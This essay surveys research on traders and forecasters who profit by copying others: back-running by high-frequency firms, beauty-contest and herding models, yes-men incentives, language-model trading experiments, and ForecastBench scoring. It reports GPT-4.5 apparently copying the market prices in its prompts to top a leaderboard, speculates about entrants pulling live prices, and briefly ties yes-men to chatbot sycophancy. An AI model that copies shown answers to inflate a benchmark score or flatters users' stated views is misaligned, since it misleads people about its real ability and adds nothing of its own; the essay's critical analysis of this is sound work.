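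van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, looked for these patterns in the 30 shares of Sweden's main index from January 2011 to March 2013. Four large institutional investors supplied records of their trades, which the researchers joined into 5,136 orders. An average order was worth $2.2 million and took a little over four hours, in 156 separate trades. The exchange at that time published the names of the firms on both sides of every trade, so the researchers could follow ten high-frequency firms by name.

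In the early hours of a buy order, the firms behaved like market makers and sold, building up a position of about $20,000 against the investor. If the order lasted more than about seven trading hours, their position was on the same side as the investor's, and it eventually reached about $300,000. Only about a sixth of the buy orders and a tenth of the sell orders lasted long enough for this change to show clearly.

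The firms and the investors might both have been responding to something else, such as a trend in the price. To check, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each order with a period when the same share had similar volume, returns and volatility but none of the four investors was trading it. The early trading against the price movement also appeared in those periods, but the later switch mostly did not, which suggests that the switch was related to the investor's order.

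The firms also built significant positions only alongside the best-informed third of orders, measured by how far the price had moved a day after each order ended. This is what we would expect from back-running, and it is hard to reconcile with predatory trading.

When the firms traded one standard deviation more in the investor's direction, the order cost the investor $4,480 more on average, and the firms earned $850 more before expenses. That increase is more than the average order's entire cost of $4,294, measured by how much worse its prices were than the price when it began. As in Yang and Zhu's model, the investor's loss is several times the tracker's gain. But van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim that the firms caused the extra cost. The firms' trading could raise the cost, but an order that moves the price a lot is also easier to notice, so a high cost could attract the firms.

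The investors seem to have reacted to being detected. After the firms changed sides, the investors' share of trading volume fell from 20% to 11% and the average size of their trades halved. However, the researchers dated the detection in hindsight, by finding the last moment when the firms' position crossed zero, and an investor whose order is nearly complete might slow down anyway.

Hirschey's study of NASDAQ finds anticipation over a much shorter time. As van Kervel and Menkveld summarise it, aggressive buying or selling by high-frequency traders in one second predicts similar trading by everyone else over the next 30 seconds. The fast traders may simply be the first to react to news that everyone is about to react to. But Yang and Zhu mention that the pattern is stronger when the other traders take less trouble to hide their orders, which suggests that news is not the whole explanation.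 Hirschey's data do not identify institutional orders, so they cannot show whether the fast traders were following funds.

### A fee on messages in Canada

On April 1, 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging trading firms for the messages they send to exchanges. The fee affected high-frequency firms most because they constantly place and cancel orders, and their daily orders fell by about 21%. Because the fee was an outside change that hindered high-frequency traders, it helps to separate cause from effect.

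In *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) used the regulator's records, which identify every trader by a code. They selected about 1.2 million trades or series of trades worth at least $100,000, and 68 high-frequency firms that acted as market makers. They split the cost of each large trade into price impact, which rises with the trade's size, and a fixed part that reflects the spread between buying and selling prices.

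After the fee, price impact fell by about 15%. The researchers also ranked the large traders by how well their earlier trades had done. Price impact fell by 28% for the third with the best records and by 10% for the middle third, but did not fall significantly for the bottom third. A general change in the market would probably have affected all three groups about equally, so the result suggests that high-frequency trading had been making it more expensive to act on good information.

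The fixed part of the cost, however, rose by three basis points, or 0.03% of the value traded. The two effects cancel out for a trade of about $2.1 million. Only 7% of the large trades were bigger than that, so the typical large trade became more expensive when high-frequency traders pulled back, although that 7% made up 45% of the value. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) studied the same fee and found that spreads across the market widened by 9%.

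These results support a more favourable view of high-frequency traders, in which they mainly supply liquidity by standing ready to trade at a price close to the last one. A market maker that can change its quotes quickly loses less to informed traders and can offer everyone else a better price. Informed traders therefore pay more even if the market maker never bets alongside them. *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (2020), a follow-up paper by Korajczyk and Murphy, accordingly describes the fee as increasing the subsidy that uninformed traders pay to informed ones.

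Even buying at the same time as a fund can be innocent. A market maker that has just sold 10,000 shares to a fund may have to buy 10,000 to return its position to zero, and while the fund is still buying, the two compete for the same shares. Korajczyk and Murphy tried to measure how much of the competition comes from this kind of inventory management. When no large trade was under way, the main market-making firm in a share reversed 21.6% of a moderate position within 15 minutes. During a large trade, it reversed 32.4%. They attribute the difference, a third of the 32.4%, to information the firm inferred from the fund's order, and the other two thirds to inventory management.

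That split is rough because it assumes the firm would have managed its inventory the same way without the fund. But whatever shares they already held, the firms tended to buy more when a fund was buying and sell more when a fund was selling, which is hard to explain by inventory alone. Their positions also followed the part of the funds' trading that was predictable from public data, such as recent returns and the balance between buy and sell orders.

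The evidence for back-running is fairly good, at least for long orders by well-informed funds, but the evidence that it makes markets worse overall is weaker. The same firms offered narrower spreads to everyone, and in Sweden they took the other side of the funds' orders for the first several hours. Van Kervel and Menkveld suggest that the firms might even accept a loss in those hours to find the orders worth following. They also point out that human brokers, who used to see their clients' orders directly, may have done more back-running than computers do now.

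### Who would do the research?

Another defence of back-running is that it gets information into prices sooner. If a share is worth $4 more than its price, there is some benefit in the price rising quickly, whoever does the buying. Yang and Zhu cite Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), who found that high-frequency traders on average trade in the direction of lasting price changes. But back-runners can only speed up the use of information that somebody else has gathered, and they reduce the reward for gathering it.

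Grossman and Stiglitz described the general form of this problem in 1980, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would have a reason to pay. But if nobody did research, prices couldn't reflect its results. As long as information costs something, then, a market whose prices reflect all of it cannot last.

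Their solution is "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reveal some of what informed traders know but leave enough hidden that research is still profitable. If too many traders do research, prices become so informative that research is no longer profitable, and some of them stop. If too few do, prices are often wrong and the remaining researchers earn more, which attracts others. This equilibrium depends on noise. In Kyle's model, the informed trader's expected profit is proportional to σ_u, the standard deviation of noise traders' orders, so with no noise traders to hide among, the informed trader would earn nothing.

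The number of trackers is limited for the same reason. In the two-round example, knowing the asset's value is worth $3,510 to an investor when there are no back-runners and about $2,720 when there are ten with exact signals. If the research costs $2,000, the investor does it in both markets, and the back-runners can learn about the asset from the investor's orders. If it costs $3,000, the investor does it only in the market without back-runners. Orders in the market with ten back-runners would then be only noise, and the back-runners would learn nothing about the asset, however precisely they measured those orders.

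Real markets are unlikely to reach that point, because research becomes more profitable as fewer people do it, but there is some evidence of a partial effect. Korajczyk and Murphy cite a 2018 study by Weller in which prices were less informative where algorithms did more of the trading. Yang and Zhu describe the result as more of the price change in those shares coming late, around the company's earnings announcement. One would expect this if fewer investors had paid to find out the earnings in advance.

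## Investors and employees who are paid for matching opinion

A back-runner makes money only if the fund it follows was right about the share. In other settings, the learner's payoff depends only on someone's opinion, and no outcome corrects that opinion while the learner still has anything at stake.

Keynes gave the best-known example in chapter 12 of the *General Theory*. A newspaper asks its readers to choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the reader whose choices come closest to the average preferences of all entrants wins a prize. A reader who picks personal favourites will probably lose to one who picks the faces others like. But the other readers can work this out too, so a good competitor tries to predict "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes thought that professional investors did much the same and some went several steps further.

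### Guessing what other people will guess

*Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) analyzes how this kind of guessing affects a price. Suppose every investor knows a public estimate that a share is worth $50. Each also has a private estimate, which has its own error but is right on average. If the two estimates are equally precise, an investor whose private estimate is $60 should value the share at $55, halfway between them.

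To forecast the average investor's valuation, the same investor has to guess the average private estimate. Private errors cancel out over many investors, so that average equals the true value, which the investor estimates at $55. The average investor's valuation will be halfway between this and the public $50, so the forecast is $52.50. Repeating the step gives a forecast of what investors on average expect the average valuation to be.

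| What the investor forecasts | Weight on the private estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The share's value | 1/2 | $55.00 |
| The average valuation | 1/4 | $52.50 |
| The average forecast of the average valuation | 1/8 | $51.25 |

In general, the weight on the private estimate after k steps is

(β / (α + β))^k

where α is the precision of the public estimate and β that of the private one (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). With enough steps the weight falls to almost nothing, and everyone forecasts the public figure.

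Investors give the public estimate so much weight because other investors use it too. If it is $5 too low, every investor's valuation is too low, and averaging the valuations doesn't remove the error. An accurate forecast of average opinion therefore has to include that error.

Now suppose the share is really worth $60, and that each day's price equals the average forecast of the next day's price. Three days before the share pays out, it trades at $51.25. It then rises to $52.50 and $55, and pays $60. Investors on average think it is worth $55 the whole time, so for two days the price is below even their own valuation. Allen and colleagues found the same slow reaction in a fuller model in which investors also learn from prices. They point out that it resembles momentum, the tendency of share prices to keep moving in the same direction for up to a year. Investors in the model always sell after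 one period, which exaggerates the effect, although Allen and colleagues argue that professional fund managers often have short horizons.

They compare this with an earlier model, Morris and Shin (2002), in which people want to match each other as well as the truth. In a simple case, the public and private estimates are equally precise. If each person's penalty depends equally on the distance from the truth and from the average answer, people give their private information a weight of one third. If nine tenths of the penalty depends on the average answer, that weight falls to 9%. If the whole penalty does, everyone can announce the public figure and ignore their private information.

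### Research that pays only if others do it too

In Kyle's market, an informed trader does best when nobody else has the same information. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that a trader who has to sell soon can do better when others have the same information. As the head of foreign exchange at a large American bank said in 1988, "I can't afford to be five steps ahead of everybody else in the market."

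In their model, an asset's value is the sum of two unrelated parts, a and b, and each trader has time to study only one. A random half of the traders' orders go through early and the rest go through later, after which everyone sells.

If traders hold the asset until its value is public, they divide themselves between studying a and studying b in the way that makes prices most informative. When too many people study a, most of what they learn is already in the price, and b becomes more profitable to study. But if traders always sell before the value is public, knowing b is useless unless other people trade on it, because nothing else will make the price reflect b before they sell. A trader who has studied a can profit when many others have too, because if this trader's order goes through early, the later orders push the price further in the same direction. The only stable results are that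 everyone studies a or everyone studies b.

Most traders research the same subject only when their horizon is very short. In a numerical example with 20 traders and equally useful information on each subject, a 25% chance that the value becomes public before they sell is enough to make them split evenly between subjects. At 5%, most of them choose the same one. So traders can be paid for matching opinion most of the time and still do independent research, as long as the actual value determines their profit often enough.

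Traders may even study something unrelated to the asset's value, such as patterns in a price chart. If enough of them act on the same pattern, the price moves the way the pattern predicts. If everyone did this, market makers would realise that orders contained no information about the asset and would stop adjusting the price, so the chart-readers need some traders who know the value. Froot and colleagues proved that both groups can trade profitably side by side, but relied on simulations to show that some traders would choose the chart when they could study the value instead.

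The herding also disappears if well-informed buyers who will wait for the outcome arrive just as the short-term traders sell. Froot and colleagues accept this but argue that herding would probably return in a more realistic market where new traders keep arriving.

### Telling managers what they already think

Employees often have to match one person's opinion instead of a crowd's. Suppose a manager asks an employee to estimate demand for a new product. Careful research is hard work, and the manager can't see how much of it the employee does. If the company launches the product, sales will eventually show whether the estimate was good, but if it drops the product, nobody will find out. The manager can still compare the employee's estimate with their own rough one and pay more when the two are close. This rewards work because careful research usually brings the employee's estimate closer to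 the truth, and the manager's estimate is somewhere near the truth as well.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that paying employees for matching their manager's estimate encourages them to conform. Employees usually have some idea of what the manager thinks, and they can use it to predict the estimate.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the employee's own finding is typically off by 3 units, the manager's estimate by 4, and the employee's impression of the manager's estimate by 5. These are standard deviations, the errors are independent, and nobody had any idea of the answer beforehand. The report that comes closest to the manager's estimate on average is

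report = (1 − w) × finding + w × impression

w = (3² + 4²) / (3² + 4² + 5²) = 0.5

If the employee finds demand of 100 but thinks the manager believes it is 80, a report of 90 pays best. Some of that shift would be sensible anyway, since the manager's view is evidence about demand. An employee whose pay depended on the truth would give their impression of the manager's view a weight of 18% and report about 96. The rest of the shift, from about 96 to 90, is an attempt to match the manager's error.

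Managers in this example are typically off by 4 on their own. Combining their estimate with the employee's honest finding reduces the error to 2.4, but combining it with the shaded report reduces it only to 3.3. This is true even for a manager who knows exactly how much the employee shades, because the manager doesn't know what impression the employee had.

The impression also reduces the employee's reward for careful work. Suppose a careless finding would be off by 6 and a careful one by 3. Careful work then cuts the average squared gap between the report and the manager's estimate by 27 if the employee knows nothing about the manager's view, but by only 4.4 if the employee has the impression. To make careful work equally worthwhile for the employee with the impression, the manager would have to pay about six times as much for agreement.

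But stronger incentives can make the reports less honest. An employee who gives equal weight to avoiding misreporting and avoiding the loss of pay from disagreeing would report 95, halfway between 90, which pays best, and 100, the honest figure. If the manager made agreement six times as important, the report would drop to about 91. With no payment for agreement, the employee would report 100 but have no financial reason to do the research.

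Prendergast concludes that to keep employees honest, firms may do best to give up incentive pay. Conformity also tends to centralise decisions. In reply, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a better-designed "integrity contract" can get both effort and truthful reports. The scoring rules known as peer prediction have the same aim.

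The economist Robin Hanson makes a different objection in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A manager in Prendergast's position should keep quiet until the report is in, because an employee who already knows the manager's estimate can simply repeat it. Yet managers surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions very clear. Hanson suggests that this is because managers have managers too, who may think less of someone whose own staff disagree with them. If so, the manager gains from the agreement even when the report is useless. (Users of chatbots often reveal their opinions as well, which makes sycophancy easier to learn.)

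### Looking capable and trying to be right

People can also gain from agreeing when nobody set out to reward agreement. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) consider managers who want to look capable. In their model, capable managers tend to notice the same evidence, while the others see only noise, so when two managers disagree, both look less capable. Froot and colleagues cite this model as an explanation of herding among corporate managers.

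Suppose that half of all managers are capable and always recognise the better of two investments, and that the other half choose at random. Two managers each act on their own judgement. If they agree, an observer who doesn't yet know the result should raise the estimated chance that each is capable from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, the estimate should fall to 33%. The manager who chooses second can avoid disagreeing by copying the first. In Scharfstein and Stein's own model the result does become public, but copying still helps. Even capable managers are sometimes wrong, and they tend to be wrong together, so a mistake damages a manager's reputation less when others have made it too.

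People in an information cascade also ignore their own evidence, but they do so because they are trying to get the answer right. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described how this happens. For example, customers might choose between two restaurants one after another. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time and can see where earlier customers went, but not what tips they had. If the first two pick the same restaurant, the third should follow them even with a tip for the other one, because two tips outweigh one. The fourth customer therefore learns nothing new from the third's choice and should follow for the same reason.

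The first two customers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they choose differently, the next customer has only a private tip to go on, and the process starts again. This assumes that the second customer trusts their own tip when it conflicts with the first customer's choice. About 16% of cascades lead to the worse restaurant, however many people join. Pooling the tips of a hundred customers would almost never give the wrong answer.

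*Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) separates theories of herding based on social learning and cascades from those based on effects on people's payoffs and reputations. The two kinds of herding respond differently to new evidence. A customer who privately reads a reliable review will leave the queue outside the worse restaurant, but an employee paid for matching the manager's opinion has no financial reason to change a report after privately learning that the manager is wrong.

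### Herding among professionals and language models

Cascades should be less likely in a market than in a choice between two restaurants, because every purchase raises the price. If the price already reflects what earlier buyers knew, copying them brings no profit, and traders should use their own information instead.

Cipriani and Guarino (2009) tested this with 32 professionals from financial firms in London. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the experiment with four language models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3, and Amazon's Nova Pro.

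In the experiment, an asset starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth 0 or 100. Traders receive a white or blue signal about the value, which is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and all earlier trades. Before each trade, they state what they would do after seeing each colour. Profits depend on the asset's true value, so traders are not paid for agreeing with anyone.

The experiment had two main versions. In one, the price fully reflected earlier trades, and traders always did best by following their own signals. In the other, the market maker believed there was only a 15% chance that anything had happened to change the asset's value, so it treated most orders as noise and barely moved the price. Traders who had a signal knew that something had happened, so earlier orders were more informative to them than the price suggested, and they could profit by following the crowd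 against their own signals.

| Share of decisions | Professionals, price keeps up | Models, price keeps up | Professionals, price lags | Models, price lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both signals | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follows one signal, doesn't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Makes the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| – of which, herding with the majority | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
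| Never trades, whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trades against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The professionals did not herd much either. When the price kept up, they traded against the majority more often than they followed it. When it lagged, herding would have been most profitable in about 40% of decisions, but they herded in only about 4%. The original results don't give the exact split between herding and opposing the majority, so Hansen and Lee estimated it by simulation.

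The models herded even less, partly by mistake. In one market with a lagging price, four traders had bought, one had sold and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. Those values would be right if the signal were the only information, but the earlier orders raised them to 96 and 83, so the model should have bought either way. The same oversight explains why the models sometimes opposed the majority in the other version. Once earlier purchases had pushed the price above 70, the asset looked too expensive whatever the signal.

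Individual models also differed widely from the averages. When the price kept up, Llama 3 followed both signals 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so less than 40% of the time, less often than the professionals did.

In Hansen and Lee (2026), a revised version with the same title, prompts that explained when herding was optimal made the models herd in 47% of decisions, although herding would have been best in 82%. The models also responded to the colours of the signals, which would not affect a trader that simply calculated expected values. With green for good news and red for bad, they followed their signals 99% of the time. When the colours were reversed, that fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news and sold on good.

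### Language models in a market prone to bubbles

Hansen and Lee's experiment tests whether traders use other people's information well, but it doesn't reward them for anticipating opinion. An older type of laboratory market does reward this, because traders can resell an overpriced asset at an even higher price. Human traders in these markets often produce bubbles followed by crashes.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran an experimental market with an asset that paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1 each period, with equal probability, while cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, traders could exchange the asset for 14 units of cash. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so the asset was worth 14 throughout, and the instructions contained everything traders needed to work this out.

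The researchers filled three markets with 20 copies of each of six language models and compared them with 19 human markets. The average human price typically missed the true value by about 21, more than the asset was worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o missed it by less than 1. GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 missed it by 4 or 5 and produced bubbles much smaller than the human ones. Mistral Large produced an even smaller bubble, and Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the asset too low.

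These results show that some models could recognise the right price and keep to it, at least when trading with copies of themselves. They are weaker evidence that the models would resist a bubble started by other traders. When Henning and colleagues put all six models in the same market, one of the three runs produced a noticeable bubble, although its peak was lower than in the human markets. The models are also old now, and the experiment is a classic that may have appeared in their training data.

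A later study, *Machine Spirits* (2026), found that frontier models shifted from trading on an asset's value to following trends when they traded with trend-followers. This can be sensible while others keep buying, but it also means that a model's good behaviour among copies of itself is little evidence of how it will behave in a market full of speculators. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reported that no experiment had tested whether AI traders herd more when a market is under stress. The paper argues that whether herding is individually rational makes no difference to the risk of large losses, because traders who all sell at once for good reasons can still sink the price.

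## AI forecasters that copy the market price

The language models in those experiments traded in artificial markets. ForecastBench, a public test from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models to forecast real events. For half of the questions, it first shows some of the models a real market price. As in steam chasing, the final score depends on how the events turn out.

The Institute releases 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public statistics. One asked whether a measure of expected inflation would rise over the next year. The other half are market questions, which come from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One of these asked whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030. Some of the sites combine their members' forecasts without running a market, but ForecastBench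 treats the combined forecast like a market price.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Institute prepares each question set ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey human forecasters. The price in a model's prompt is therefore about ten days old. Models on the Tournament leaderboard receive this price, and their developers may add search tools or combine several models. Models on the Baseline leaderboard get neither prices nor tools.

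Some prediction-market questions stay open for years. In its original design, ForecastBench scored forecasts on open questions by their squared distance from the market's forecast the day before, then used the actual outcome once it was known. Until then, the score measured agreement with the market. If the market put the chance of a Mars landing at 5% and stayed there, a model that copied it would get a perfect score of 0, while one that answered 1% would get a worse score of 0.0016, even if 1% was the better estimate. Karger and colleagues expected the provisional scores to be a reasonable guide to the final ones because crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the deadline approaches.

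They also expected that some developers might scrape prices from the sites. To keep anyone from gaining an advantage that way, the benchmark filled in any market question a model left blank with the price on the day the forecast was due. A model that left a question blank was therefore scored on a more recent price than the one in the prompt.

### GPT-4.5 and the price in its prompt

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on market questions, although it was eight months old and several newer models had joined the leaderboard. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger traced this to GPT-4.5 copying the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point.

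A high correlation with the market price doesn't by itself prove copying, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would agree with the market on most of those. But GPT-4.5 answered from a basic prompt with no access to news, so it had little besides the price that could explain why its forecasts on current events were so close to the market's.

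The best scores on market questions improved by 0.036 Brier points a year on the Baseline leaderboard, where models can't see the market price, but by only 0.015 on the Tournament leaderboard, where they can. A model that copies an accurate price already scores well, so a more capable successor has little room to improve. Showing the price therefore made progress look less than half as fast.

### Parity with superforecasters

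Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 they still led ForecastBench with an overall Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reported that several AI systems had caught up. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Chance could easily explain the difference between its score and the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). On market questions alone, it ranked higher than the superforecasters, which the Institute considered notable because these questions often require judgement about one-off events.

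Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The newer AI systems have answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the Institute agrees becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked largely alone. That seems overstated, because Karger and colleagues say participants could see and discuss each other's forecasts from about halfway through the nine-day exercise.

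It also complained that the Institute's report ignored copying. It cited a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the market but no better. In one explanation, the system said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Copying can't account for all of the progress, though. Dataset questions have no market price, and 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on them in July, at least provisionally. A more recent comparison comes from Metaculus, which runs tournaments where professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus has hidden the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance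 (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition. By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

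### What copying the price would score

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much of an AI system's score on market questions could come from the price alone, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved questions. It is a pseudonymous forum post, but its code is public.

ForecastBench has to compare forecasters who answered different questions, so it takes each forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the market's Brier score on the same questions. If D is the difference, and C is the market's average Brier score over all market questions, the published score is

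Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + D))

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced this index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people find squared probabilities intuitive. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 50.

The market price in this formula is the one on the day the forecast was due. A forecaster who submitted that price would have D = 0. In August 2026, C was 0.0769, so that forecaster would score 72.26. The price in the prompts is ten days older and its Brier score is 0.0076 worse, so anyone who submitted it unchanged would score 70.93. The table converts the scores back into Brier scores for comparison.

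| Forecasts on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every question | 50 | 0.250 |
| The benchmark's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The shown price, unchanged | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| The price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 | 0.060 |
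| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The Institute runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Without the price, the models did hardly better than answering 50% every time. Adding it raised their score by more than 16 points, but they would have scored almost three points higher still by repeating the price, so on average their changes to it made the forecasts worse.

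Dominus also tested 527 entries separately. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about one in 40 entries exactly as good as the market would look significantly better by luck. Two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), passed the uncorrected test, which is about as many as one would expect by luck among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market.

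Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve an uncorrected test because other people had already named them. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out for its high score on largely the same questions.

The test of the 442 forecasters used the differences D, which compare them with the newer price on the due date. This was stricter than comparing them with the price they saw, which is the one the post describes them as having lost to. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored above 70.93, the score for repeating the shown price, although some may have been lucky.

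Scores from different months are also hard to compare. In April 2026, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and their advantage over the market had not changed. The score fell because the questions that resolved in the meantime were harder for the market, which raised C.

### The price ten days later

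The closest parallel to steam chasing on ForecastBench would be to exploit price changes since the Institute recorded the price. On 3,175 resolved questions, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the due date had a score of 0.0767. By copying the new price instead of the old one, a model could lower its Brier score by 0.0076 without analyzing any of the events. This is worth 1.33 points on the index, more than a quarter of the gap between copying the shown price and matching the superforecasters.

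Suppose the prompt gives a price of 40%, the price has since risen to 55%, and the true probability is 55%. A forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.27, and a forecast of 55% has an expected score of 0.2475. The gain of 0.0225 is the square of the 15-point move. As long as the later price is right on average, the average gain equals the average squared move, so a gain of 0.0076 corresponds to a typical move of about nine points in ten days.

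A model could collect this gain by looking up the new price. Predicting the move is much harder, because if the old price showed which way the next move would go, traders would already have acted on it. The model would need to know the news from those ten days and judge how traders would react, which is much of what an ordinary forecaster does. A steam chaser can also make a profit by betting at the old odds, while a model that submits the new price only matches the market.

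No public evidence shows that any model on ForecastBench copies the market price, whether by reusing old prices or looking up current ones. In April 2026, Good Judgment wrote in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that it would be surprising if other entrants had not started pulling live prices. Bastani and colleagues had already pointed out that using current prices would work better than copying the old ones. One of Cassi's entries was named "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests some adjustment towards a crowd's forecast, but the name doesn't show which crowd or how large the adjustment was.

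Forecasts alone can't show whether a forecaster copied the market price. Dominus found that one anonymous entry was within half a point of the market price on 67% of questions. The entry could have copied the price or reached similar conclusions from the same news, especially where the answer was nearly certain. Outside developers don't publish their prompts, so Dominus claims only that the forecasts resemble market prices.

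### What a forecast adds to the price

A forecaster can score worse than the market and still provide information that the price lacks. Suppose 100 questions all have a price of 50%, and half of the events happen. A copier answers 50% every time, matches the market's Brier score of 0.25 and adds nothing. An overconfident forecaster answers 95% for half of the questions, where the events happen 70% of the time, and 5% for the other half, where they happen 30% of the time. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.2725, worse than the copier's. But someone who noticed the overconfidence could change the forecasts to 70% and 30% and score 0.21, better than the market's 0.25.

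*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measures how much information a forecast adds to the market price. The method fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast. It then calculates how much higher, on average per question, the second model's natural log probability for the actual outcome is than the first's. This difference is the information the forecast adds, in nats. In the example, the copier adds 0 nats and the overconfident forecaster adds 0.082.

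Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026, language models added about 0.001 nats. That is about as useful as sorting fifty-fifty questions into one group where 52% of the events happen and another where 48% do. Newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the one round for which their forecasts are available.

Small samples inflate the measure, because adding any second input improves the fit a little by chance. With N questions, a worthless forecast is expected to improve the fit by 1/(2N) nats. For 50 questions that is 0.01 nats, ten times the contribution that Vaticinus Research found, so Vaticinus subtracted the expected improvement from every result.

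The comparison with people is still uncertain. It rests on 23 superforecasters and 56 questions, and when Vaticinus Research scored the models on the same questions, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.004 to 0.177 nats. Most of the models answered from basic prompts with at most a few news summaries, so it isn't surprising that their forecasts added little information to the market price. Systems from outside teams, which did their own research, added about 0.004 nats, but almost all of that gain disappeared when the researchers left out the best round. Vaticinus Research builds forecasting systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

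Ranking models instead by how far they beat the market doesn't separate copiers from independent forecasters. When all models answer the same questions, this subtracts the market's score from every model's score and leaves the order unchanged. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 model set-ups. The closest was a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, and 14 of the top 15 set-ups were given the price.

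### Using a price that is already there

Ignoring a good market price is bad forecasting. People who need to know how likely an event is have no reason to care whether the estimate came from original research, and bettors who rely on average odds also use existing prices. The superforecasters also saw market prices in 2024, and one of them explained a forecast with the words "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." If forecasters should use good prices when they have them, the Institute's baseline models copied too little.

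But anyone with access to the market can read the price without an AI system. A forecaster is useful if it can improve on the price or forecast when there is no price, and a high rank earned by copying is not evidence that it can do either. Good Judgment writes that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are scarce. The baseline models' scores fell from 68.1 to 51.5 without a price, which suggests how badly a copier could do on such questions. Copiers also depend on other people's research, as back-runners do.

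Dominus wants the leaderboard to mark the score a model would get by repeating the price it was shown, so readers can see which entries are above it. Vaticinus Research would publish accuracy and added information in separate columns. Neither proposes hiding prices from models.

### Training on prices

Developers can also use market prices to train forecasters. Outcomes are a noisy training signal. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, the right forecast is 30%, but a forecast of 0% will score better seven times out of ten. A model that learns from outcomes has to average out this noise over many events, while an accurate market price of 30% gives it the right target immediately.

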